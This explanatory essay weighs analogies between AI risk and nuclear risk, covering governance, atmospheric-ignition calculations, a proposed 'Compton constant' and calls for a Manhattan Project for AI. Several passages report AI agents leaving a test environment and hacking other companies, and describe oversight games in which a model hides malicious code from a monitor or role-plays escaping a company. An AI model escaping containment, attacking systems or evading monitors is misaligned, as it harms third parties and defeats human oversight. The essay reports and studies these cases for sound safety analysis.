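# Comparing AI risk to nuclear risk: the analogies used in public debate and where they break down

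## What is being compared, and how an argument from analogy works

Since 2023, heads of AI companies, government officials and scientists have often compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons. Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, which a few companies build. People who make the comparison mean different things by it. Some mean the number of people who could die. Others mean the Manhattan Project (the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs), the control of uranium, international inspection, or the deterrence that kept the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other. One can accept one of these comparisons and reject the others, because each depends on different facts about bombs and about AI.

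### How a bomb and a frontier model are made

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, meaning enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope used in uranium bombs, and it behaves chemically just like the rest. To separate it, a state spins uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges, each of which raises the share of uranium-235 slightly, until it reaches roughly 90 percent. A state can instead run uranium in a reactor, where some of it turns into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium from the spent fuel. Both methods require large plants and specialised equipment. Governments have built every nuclear weapon so far and keep them under guard. A bomb's only use is to explode, which destroys it.

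To build a frontier model, developers buy or rent many thousands of specialised chips, whose combined calculating power is called compute, and gather an enormous body of text, images and code. During training, the model predicts, for example, the next word of a text, software measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called the model weights, to make later predictions slightly better. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse some requests, test it, and release it, possibly to millions of users. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Training is slow and very expensive, but the finished weights are a file that can be copied quickly and cheaply, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the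 model.

Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that the two technologies share one feature that makes them easier to control, which is their reliance on scarce physical inputs. A bomb requires enrichment or reprocessing, a frontier model requires advanced chips, and few actors have either on a large scale. They think the important similarities end there. A power station can run on nuclear fuel without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so the United States can help nearly 50 countries with nuclear energy on the condition that they do neither. A model's peaceful and harmful uses can't be separated this way, because the same system that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Ownership also differs. By their count, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

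The claim that peaceful and military nuclear technology are easy to tell apart is slightly overstated, because a centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb-grade uranium. But an inspector can measure how enriched the uranium is, and no comparable measurement of a model's weights distinguishes a peaceful model from a dangerous one.

### Who makes the comparison

By 2015, a few scholars were studying the early nuclear age for lessons about AI. The wider public debate grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Within months, leading researchers signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea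 IA*, a Romanian report on an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, gives examples of prominent people who make the comparison. Elon Musk has called AI much more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, tells employees to read *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and has likened himself to Leo Szilard, one of the physicists behind the Manhattan Project. Sam Altman of OpenAI often brings up the IAEA, and John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, has also done so. In 2026, War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* described the comparison as ubiquitous and said it had prevailed over some fifty other analogies.

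Matthijs Maas catalogued those rivals in 2023, in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He found 55 and sorted them by what they describe: what AI is (a brain, a black box), how it works (an agent, an autocomplete on steroids), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what people use it for, and what side effects it has. He lists nuclear weapons under use, as the example of a "critical strategic asset", and notes that this frame draws policymakers' attention to geopolitics, races between states, and proliferation (the spread of a dangerous capability to more states or groups). That list does not include bias, fraud or lost jobs. Maas doesn't think any metaphor is the correct one. He advises asking which features a metaphor highlights, which it hides, and what other metaphor could have served the same purpose.

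Legislation has often started from something other than the nuclear analogy. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, points out that the European Union's AI Act draws on risk management from product safety law. In her reading, nuclear models dominate mainly in proposals about global catastrophe and international security.

### How the argument works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) breaks an argument from analogy into two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that a familiar thing and a less familiar one are alike in known ways. The second is that the familiar thing has a further property. The conclusion is that the less familiar thing has that property too, or a similar one. Here the familiar thing would be nuclear weapons and the less familiar one AI. The conclusion never follows with certainty.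 The psychologist Dedre Gentner writes in *Analogy* (2025) that once people have matched up two things, they project onto the less familiar one whatever else is connected to the shared structure in the familiar one. She calls these projections candidate inferences, and people still have to check them.

In 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued by analogy that it was "not unreasonable to think" that living things inhabited the other planets. Like Earth, they orbit the sun, take their light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a test for judging such arguments. There must be a clear connection, in the familiar case, between the shared features and the inferred one, and there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case. This test is better than counting similarities and subtracting differences, which in Reid's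 example gives weight to features that have nothing to do with life. A disanalogy is any difference that weakens the conclusion, and it is critical if it breaks the connection.

By this test, sunlight is a strong point of similarity because nearly all life on Earth depends on it, and having moons is a weak one. Life on Earth also needs liquid water, which isn't on Reid's list, and a planet without any is a poor candidate for life even if it has moons. Still, Reid only wanted to show that the idea deserved a look, and a weak analogy can be enough for that.

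Counting similarities and differences doesn't work for AI either. Klyman and Piliero's chart comparing AI with nuclear weapons lists ten of each, but that count doesn't show whether, for example, inspection would work for AI. The chart lists "Poses catastrophic risks" as a similarity, which is a reason to want inspectors but doesn't help them find anything. Nuclear inspectors can find things because fissile material is scarce and hard to hide, so the useful question is whether something in AI is also scarce and hard to hide.

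In a 2026 Foreign Affairs interview, *The AI Trilemma*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby used a nuclear analogy to suggest that a somewhat stronger China in AI might be stabilising. He observed that the United States dropped atomic bombs only while no other country had them. Once others had them, the consequences became too severe, and nobody used one again. A rival's bombs discourage a nuclear attack because the rival can retaliate. This reasoning covers only part of what people fear from AI. It applies if one government attacks another that can answer in kind, but not to an accident in a company's laboratory or a criminal who downloads a model, because a rival's strength discourages neither. The historical evidence is also thin, since the United States dropped both bombs in the last days of a world war and none in the four years of monopoly that followed.

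The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a common rule of thumb that an analogy is weaker the less we know about the two things being compared. In a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026), participants described the catastrophic risks of nuclear weapons use as certain and comparatively well understood, and those of AI as uncertain, changing, and spread across military and civilian life. If they are right, even a well-built nuclear analogy supports its conclusion about AI only weakly.

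### What scholars use the comparison for

Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history or strategy to discuss AI governance. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace". She then followed up reference lists. She excluded works that discuss the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, make no recommendations, or only argue for extending existing agreements to AI weapons.

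She sorts the literature into four problem areas. Scholars of the technology's early development look mostly at the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first postwar attempts at international control, and ask, among other things, whether secrecy helped. Scholars of international security borrow ideas from the study of deterrence and arms races, although most of them decline to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, since AI has uses across the economy and isn't a specific weapon. The largest disputes about institutions and agreements are over whether inspections by anything like the IAEA could verify what people do with software. Scholars of domestic safety regulation look at the rules for nuclear power stations.

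Hatz's main finding is that these authors often use the comparison to borrow concepts, draw cautionary lessons, or widen the range of policies people are willing to consider, rather than to copy a nuclear policy. In her view, critics who list the differences between AI and bombs miss this, because none of these three uses requires the two to be closely alike.

That is most convincing for concepts, and journalists also use analogies this way. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, starts from J. Robert Oppenheimer's image of America and the Soviet Union as two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. He finds it too hopeful for AI and prefers one from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, in which two enemies hold matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither would strike a match on purpose, but either could start the fire by provocation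 or mistake. This is a helpful way to describe a race between companies, whether or not AI resembles uranium. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) grants that no historical analogy fits perfectly but sticks to nuclear arms control, partly because people in AI already share intuitions about deterrence. Its other reason is that nuclear arms control addressed existential-level risks comparable to those from military AI, which is a factual claim that a shared vocabulary does not support.

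Hatz seems only half right about cautionary lessons. Many writers in her review argue that an "IAEA for AI" would struggle because software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and that argument rests entirely on a difference between the two. Another lesson comes from the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. One study in her review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance, and warns that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. This is an ordinary argument from analogy that holds only if today's governments would refuse for the same reason, so it has to pass Bartha's test.

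Using the analogy to widen the range of policies under discussion is another case of Reid's modest kind of argument. Between 1944 and 1951, serious people in several governments discussed handing the most dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. A similar idea for AI compute is therefore worth considering, although the nuclear version failed and the precedent is no evidence that an AI version would succeed.

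Hatz's selection also limits what she can show. She collected works by people who already thought nuclear history was worth studying for lessons about AI, so it isn't surprising that they found some. She reviewed scholarship and policy reports, not speeches, interviews or newspaper columns, and a careful paper on treaty verification is poor evidence about what happens when a chief executive compares his product to the bomb in one sentence.

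### When "nuclear" means power stations

Some speakers compare AI to nuclear reactors rather than bombs. Altman, for example, has suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American agency that oversees nuclear power plants. This changes the argument considerably, because a company can own a reactor and run it for profit, the feared event is an accident, and the state allows the activity on conditions. AI companies resemble reactor operators much more than weapons laboratories, and this analogy doesn't depend on deterrence or on keeping the technology to a handful of countries.

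The proposals Hatz found here are correspondingly practical. Developers would have to show in advance that their activities keep certain risks below set thresholds, a principle nuclear safety regulators call affirmative safety. A single outside body would audit them. Companies would decide ahead of time which events, including near-misses, they must report. For very large accidents, one author draws on nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible, caps what it owes, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. Hatz describes this part of the literature as quite optimistic. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) likewise argues that governing AI domestically is more urgent than building international frameworks.

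The weak point is the risk threshold. An operator can show that a reactor stays below it because engineers understand fairly well how reactors fail. Several of Hatz's authors concede that AI systems are black boxes and that regulators may not be able to define "safe" clearly for them. They suggest adapting the regulatory model, for instance by having private auditors check security and management while a public body runs the tests that matter most to safety. Unlike a reactor, an AI model's weights may also leave the site the regulator licensed.

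### Control, spread and warning

Three questions come up in nearly every dispute about the comparison, whichever part of nuclear history is involved.

One point of comparison is whether people can control the technology. A bomb sits in storage until somebody arms it, and the worry is who will do that. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking many actions on computers, can also do things nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they left a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

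*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences but not in its physics, because fission takes rare materials and complex infrastructure, while models spread cheaply once somebody releases the weights. A new user only has to download a published model, whereas a new nuclear state has to repeat much of the work of the earlier ones.

Warning time is the interval between a recognisable sign of danger and the point after which action is too late. For a bomb programme it can be years, because plants are large and intelligence agencies look for them. For a missile in flight it is half an hour or less. For AI, people disagree about what the sign would be, and several of the scholars in Hatz's review note that there has been no AI equivalent of Hiroshima to produce agreement.

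## Comparing the size and likelihood of catastrophe

The best-known comparison of AI with nuclear war is the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as ...". More than 350 people had signed by that day, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders didn't sign. Some signatories had worked on nuclear risks, including Angela Kane, who had run disarmament affairs at the United Nations, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist who had studied nuclear winter for decades.

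The signatories made a claim about priorities, but they didn't say how AI would kill everyone, how likely that was, or whether it was a greater danger than nuclear war. The Center deliberately kept the text short, explaining in a preamble that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might help. A text this short can also attract signatures from people who disagree about nearly everything else.

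On the day of release, people were already treating a shared place on a list of priorities as a claim about equal size. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Roose's paraphrase was that AI should count as a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars.

Elon Musk had gone further five years earlier, calling AI "far more dangerous than nukes" at the South by Southwest festival in March 2018. He meant only superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. According to Syrmopoulos, in *Elon Musk Warns ‘AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes’*, Musk expected narrower systems to eliminate jobs and improve weapons without threatening the species. His evidence, quoted in SecurityBrief Asia's *Musk says AI 'more dangerous than nukes'*, was the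 speed of progress at the board game Go. Within six to nine months, AlphaGo went from losing to fairly good players to beating world champions, and its successor then beat AlphaGo 100 games to none. Musk concluded that AI needed a regulator, because nobody would allow just anyone to build nuclear warheads.

Fast progress at Go doesn't show how many people a superintelligence would kill or how likely it is to do so, and ranking AI against nuclear weapons requires some idea of both. But Musk's conclusion that AI needs oversight doesn't depend on the ranking. It would still be odd to leave AI without oversight if it were a tenth as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

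### What people know about each danger

The immediate effects of nuclear weapons are unusually well documented. Investigators, including the British Mission to Japan (1946), studied the damage in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and governments have since set off about two thousand test explosions. Physicists can calculate the blast and heat from a bomb of a given size.

Less is known about nuclear winter, the effect that matters most to a comparison with extinction. In this scenario, smoke from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight, and harvests would fail far from the fighting. Scientists have to study this with climate models because no war has burned that many cities at once.

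The probability of nuclear war is even harder to estimate. Only one country has used nuclear weapons, in one war, which is too little to give a reliable frequency. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' March 2026 report, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment attributes the Cuban Missile Crisis and similar moments to a mixture of misperception, poor communication, bad incentives and organisational failure. These factors vary between governments and crises. According to the report, recent events have also reopened arguments about deterrence, and New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, has expired.

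People broadly agree about what nuclear weapons would do to a city but disagree about whether anyone will use them. With AI, they disagree about both how a catastrophe would happen and how likely it is. Participants in the Federation's discussion had this contrast in mind.

### Could the first bomb have ignited the air?

People who want to quantify AI risk often cite an episode from the Manhattan Project in which physicists calculated whether a specific world-ending disaster was possible.

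In July 1942 a small group met at Berkeley to discuss bomb physics. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among its members. They were considering a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an ordinary atomic explosion would make heavy hydrogen nuclei fuse and release far more energy. Teller asked whether the same heat might also make nuclei in the air fuse. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If each reaction heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the reactions would spread through the whole atmosphere.

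In a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled what followed. Robert Oppenheimer called it a "terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. Bethe did some calculations and found the reaction incredibly unlikely. He thought this quickly convinced Teller, and convinced Oppenheimer when he returned. Konopinski later did more thorough calculations at Los Alamos.

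These calculations compare how fast hot air gains energy from nuclear reactions with how fast it loses energy through radiation from its electrons. This radiation escapes easily because the surrounding air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if the hot air gains energy faster than it loses it.

In August 1946, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin examined whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere in Los Alamos report LA-602. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger by counting every collision as a reaction. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature, according to the abstract quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, which they found disquieting. But to sustain such temperatures, a bomb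 would have to heat a ball of air more than a hundred metres across, which would take on the order of a thousand tonnes of bomb material, completely burned.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" ends more cautiously than its abstract suggests. It concludes that further work is highly desirable because the argument is complex and the experimental data are thin. The report came out thirteen months after the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, so it may not match the wartime reasoning exactly.

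Bethe (1946) had already given the public a simpler version of this argument. A bomb's casing and other inert parts weigh many times more than its explosive core and absorb much of the heat, so the surrounding air or water reaches only about 1 million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million degrees, and even there the most likely reactions take millions or billions of years to use up their fuel. The sun stays hot because radiation escapes from it very slowly, while a small hot region on Earth loses its heat almost at once.

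The famous probability attached to this story dates only from 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck wrote up a conversation with Compton for *The American Weekly*. She paraphrased him as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. When another writer repeated the number in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". In the 1991 interview he added that Compton had never seen the calculations.

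The number has also changed in the retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) give it as 3 × 10⁻⁵, or thirty in a million, and call the story apocryphal. The highest of these figures is ninety times the lowest.

### A "Compton constant" for AI

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-wrote that 2025 paper, wants AI companies to do what the Manhattan Project physicists did. He and his colleagues define the Compton constant as the probability that superintelligence escapes human control. Tegmark told interviewers that companies must calculate it and that it isn't enough to say "we feel good about it", PC Gamer reported. He hopes that a method shared by several companies would create political pressure to act on the result.

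Engineers in other industries already work to numerical risk limits. Engels and colleagues cite American standards of fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year for nuclear reactors. To move towards a figure for AI, they studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which one model, "Houdini", tries to outwit another, "Guard". In one game, Houdini hides malicious behaviour in a computer program and Guard inspects the code. In another, Houdini role-plays an AI trying to escape from a company over five simulated months, Guard tries to stop it, and a third model decides who won. The other two are the party game Mafia and a debate in front of a judge.

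From the win rates they worked out skill ratings like those in chess, called Elo ratings, and measured how each rating changed with a model's general ability. If Guard's rating is $G$ and Houdini's is $H$, Guard's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H-G)/400}}.$$

They then imagined a chain of supervision in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. They calculated the highest achievable chance for a final system whose general ability is 400 points above the first supervisor's, a gap that would make a chess player a ten-to-one favourite. It was 51.7 percent in Debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in the code game and 9.4 percent in the escape game. A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time,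 so the Debate figure is less encouraging than it looks.

The games are weak evidence for Tegmark's estimate of a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity, even though the failure rate in three of them is about the same. The researchers told the models to deceive, and the hidden code was often obvious to humans. In the escape game, more capable Houdinis weren't noticeably better at escaping, which doesn't fit well with the idea that greater intelligence makes escape likely. The results also depend heavily on the game, and nobody knows which game is most like supervising a real superintelligence. Engels and colleagues present the work as a first small step and want others to repeat it in more realistic settings.

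Their paper has a more durable point about repetition. Suppose control has to succeed once in every period of length $\tau$, each attempt fails with probability $p$, and a single failure is permanent. The chance of still being in control after time $t$ is then

$$P(t) = (1-p)^{t/\tau}.$$

With one attempt a year and a 10 percent chance of failure each time, the chance of having kept control falls to half in under seven years. With a 1 percent chance of failure, it takes about 69 years. The risk of igniting the atmosphere didn't accumulate with each bomb, because if one bomb can't ignite the air, a second of the same design can't either.

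### Why physicists could bound their risk

Bethe gave several reasons for trusting his answer. The particles had less energy than those physicists normally studied in the laboratory, so he was relying on a theory that had been well tested under more extreme conditions. Where a value was unknown, he could assume the most dangerous one that theory allowed, and the result was still many powers of ten short of a chain reaction. The stars offered a rough check, since they contain the same elements at higher temperatures.

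He also warned against extrapolating in the other direction, to higher energies, "where new phenomena will certainly come in". Forecasts about superintelligence require a similar extrapolation, because they concern systems more capable than any that researchers have tested. No accepted theory lets researchers use a model's weights or training to predict what it will do in new circumstances.

Assuming the worst case doesn't help with AI either. For nitrogen, the worst case was that every collision caused a reaction, and conservation of energy still showed a comfortable safety margin. For AI, the worst case is a system that tries to escape and is capable enough to succeed. Under that assumption the probability of escape is 100 percent by definition, so a regulator learns nothing from it.

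Bethe ended his 1946 article by writing that some scientists might see a remote chance that the physics was wrong, but all would agree that atomic war was an immeasurably greater danger. He didn't try to calculate the danger of war. Loss of control over AI seems to fall between ignition and war, because it depends partly on how trained systems behave and partly on how much testing companies do and whether they stop when a test goes badly. Better experiments could reduce the uncertainty about how the systems behave. But a Compton constant for AI would change whenever a company changed its practices, which makes it more like a reactor's accident rate than a constant of nature. It could still be worth calculating, and a regulator could ask a company to lower it.

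### The numbers people give

For now, the available probability estimates are mostly personal judgements. Engels and colleagues found no expert consensus in 2025. They report that Hinton, like Alan Turing before him, considered loss of control the default outcome if someone builds superintelligence. They cite a 2023 interview in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the probability at 10 to 20 percent, and report that Yann LeCun, like Hinton a pioneer of neural networks, considers it negligible. The estimates therefore range from negligible to Tegmark's 90 percent.

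These prominent individuals aren't a representative sample of the field, so their answers show how widely opinions differ but not how many researchers hold each one. They may also be answering different questions. Losing control of an AI doesn't necessarily mean extinction, and a probability that assumes superintelligence exists is higher than one that allows for the possibility that it is never built.

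Even the lower end of Amodei's range is more than 30,000 times the threshold Buck attributed to Compton. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates the problem with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing the passenger and two close relatives, and any sane passenger would refuse. The example works because the benefit is trivial. A developer who expects AI to cure major diseases would say the benefit is enormous, and one who agrees with LeCun would say there is hardly any risk. But neither answer addresses consent, since most of the people who would bear the risk from AI haven't been asked to accept it.

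### A sudden strike or a slow cascade

*Today's AI Threat*, a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objects to the picture of catastrophe behind the 2023 statement. It argues that comparing AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack revives an early Cold War way of thinking that ignores what scientists later learned about nuclear danger and that encouraged some of the worst all-or-nothing behaviour of the arms race. The article argues that nuclear winter is the better comparison because the harm from AI would come through uncertain, interacting disruptions to systems that everyone depends on. Its examples are AI-generated disinformation, polarisation through social media, and synthetic media that weaken a shared sense of reality.

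This corrects a bias, because someone who pictures AI risk as a missile strike will look for a single event to prevent and may miss damage that builds up. Panda similarly suggests that AI may spread as electricity and aviation did, affecting geopolitics and war over a long period.

The comparison has its own weaknesses. A nuclear winter would develop slowly, but its cause, a nuclear war, would be abrupt, and the way to prevent the winter is to prevent the war. Disinformation has no such trigger. A polarised electorate is also far less severe than worldwide famine, and the article's examples don't show how AI would lead from one to the other. The statement itself doesn't mention speed, and Robock, a leading expert on nuclear winter, evidently saw no conflict in signing it.

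Those who fear an abrupt loss of control reply that a gradual build-up can still end in a point of no return. Engels and colleagues write that there may be only one chance to control the first superhuman systems. Once a system can resist correction, people can't learn from the failure and try again the way they can after a plane crash. *AI 2027*, a near-future scenario widely read in AI companies, describes how this might happen. As Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) summarises it, competition with China pushes AI systems beyond human control because nobody wants to slow down, even when they see signs of acute danger. Axios calls the scenario wholly speculative, though it builds on current data about how fast models are improving. By July 2026, Tegmark had a more concrete example. After OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental agents had hacked into several other companies' systems,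 he told Democracy Now! that AI systems now have goals they can actively pursue.

The two sides would spend money differently. If harm cascades slowly, governments can watch for it and repair the damage as it occurs, so much of the work is strengthening elections, media and other institutions. If people can permanently lose control of an AI system, the safeguards have to work before anyone builds it, because later repairs would help little. A government that isn't sure which side is right has reason to do some of both, but it couldn't undo a mistake about permanent loss of control.

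AI and nuclear weapons are also hard to rank against each other because their risks overlap. According to the Federation of American Scientists' report, many AI risks make an older danger worse, such as when AI is used in autonomous weapons or in authorising a nuclear launch. If a faulty AI warning led a president to launch, the deaths would count towards both risks. A government can therefore have good reason to restrict AI in nuclear command even if it thinks superintelligence is a fantasy.

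## The call for a Manhattan Project for AI

American officials have also used nuclear history to argue for building advanced AI faster. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has twelve members who advise Congress on China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that lawmakers "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission defined AGI as systems that at least match people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, though the second criterion describes superintelligence.

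The commissioners wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to fund them. They also wanted Congress to have the defence secretary give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the highest priority in the American system for defence supplies, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. They didn't name a sum, a deadline or an agency to run the programme, and Congress was free to ignore them. All twelve commissioners voted for the report, but that vote covered all 32 of its recommendations together.

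According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commissioners considered the United States and China "neck and neck" in important technologies. InformationWeek's *The New Cold War* quotes their finding that the gap between the best American and Chinese models was closing quickly. These findings concern the quality of Chinese technology and don't show that China's government was trying to build AGI.

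### From Oak Ridge to the Genesis Mission

On 28 February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where wartime plants had enriched uranium for the first bombs. He announced "the start of Manhattan Project 2" and said that winning was critical, "just like Manhattan Project 1" (WPLN, *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*). He was there for a one-day event where more than a thousand government scientists tried out AI models on research problems. *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (Department of Energy, 2025) describes OpenAI and nine national laboratories as the hosts. Wright didn't announce a budget or a programme to build AGI.

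President Trump went further on 24 November 2025, when he launched the Genesis Mission. His executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It requires the Department of Energy to build a shared research platform that combines government supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models trained on that data, and AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify available computing resources, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge.

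The order doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It also provides no money, because only Congress can do that, and it makes everything "subject to the availability of appropriations". By October 2026 the Department of Energy had changed its vocabulary. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year and places them at the frontiers of "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". They are still research projects that use AI, not a race to build a system better than people at everything.

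Federal funding for the mission has been modest. The department committed more than $320 million in December 2025 and offered another $293 million in March 2026, according to GovConWire. For fiscal 2027, the White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new office to run the mission. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* says this sum came out of the department's existing Office of Science, and that the House spending bill gave the new office nothing. The Senate's draft allowed about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three existing offices, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. About 15 agencies have also committed more than $5 billion, and companies have committed $2.5 billion, some of it as computing time and access to models. But Darío Gil, the mission's director,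 told FedScoop that a shortage of funds was limiting its impact. He also called it a "decade-long endeavor", which doesn't fit well with the wartime urgency of the order.

### The wartime project

In August 1939 Leo Szilard wrote a letter to President Roosevelt and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign it, expecting Einstein's name to attract more attention. It warned that uranium research might lead to "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" and that Nazi Germany could be building them. Roosevelt first set up a small committee with a tiny budget. The army took charge in 1942, and the Manhattan Project tested a bomb in July 1945.

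The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. At its peak it employed around 130,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making, and neither did most of the members of Congress who voted for the money. The project accounted for 0.4 percent of the American economy in 1944, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022).

The German bomb programme turned out to be far behind. The German army had decided against an industrial effort in 1942, and late in 1944 Allied investigators found papers showing how little German scientists had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned of this, but nearly everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered two months before the first test, and the United States used the bombs on Japan. The Bulletin's article says the scientists were right to support a crash programme, given what they knew in 1942. It adds that better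 intelligence might have freed resources for the rest of the war effort and delayed nuclear weapons.

The Manhattan Project also helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy.

This history shows that a race can continue after the reason for starting it has gone, and that the winner's work can help the next competitor. It doesn't show that people should ignore warnings about a rival, since Szilard had good reason to worry.

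### How closely AI resembles it

The government was the Manhattan Project's only customer and also owned the product. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls this the most crucial difference, because the government started the bomb project and oversaw all of it, while private firms started the AI projects. Adam Tooze makes a similar point in a Financial Times column that appeared in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"). He describes the wartime project as a model of state-run industrial policy, and today's leading figures as businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest. The Commission's proposal would have done little to change this. It would have made the government a large customer of the AI companies, which would have let it stop buying but not stop the work.

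The wartime scientists could also tell when they had succeeded, because the first test showed in one morning that the bomb worked. There is no agreed test for AGI, and it would be very hard to check whether a system met the Commission's definition, which covers every task. A government that set out to "acquire" AGI could spend for years without knowing whether it had succeeded. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) sets a more modest target, to double the productivity and impact of American research, but people could still disagree about whether it had been met.

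AI work is also harder to keep secret than the work at Los Alamos, which had no customers. AI companies release their models or sell access to them, so rivals can study what each new model does. Espionage would help a rival sooner, because stolen weights are already a working model, while Soviet engineers who had Fuchs's information still had to produce plutonium and build a bomb.

Spending the same share of today's American economy as the Manhattan Project did, 0.4 percent of about $30 trillion, would mean roughly $120 billion a year. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who says American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. They have therefore reached the scale of the Manhattan Project without a government programme. The $1.2 billion request for the Genesis office is about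 one percent of the $120 billion figure. A lack of money is therefore a poor reason for a federal crash programme, although supporters could still want one to speed up the supply of electricity and chips or to improve security.

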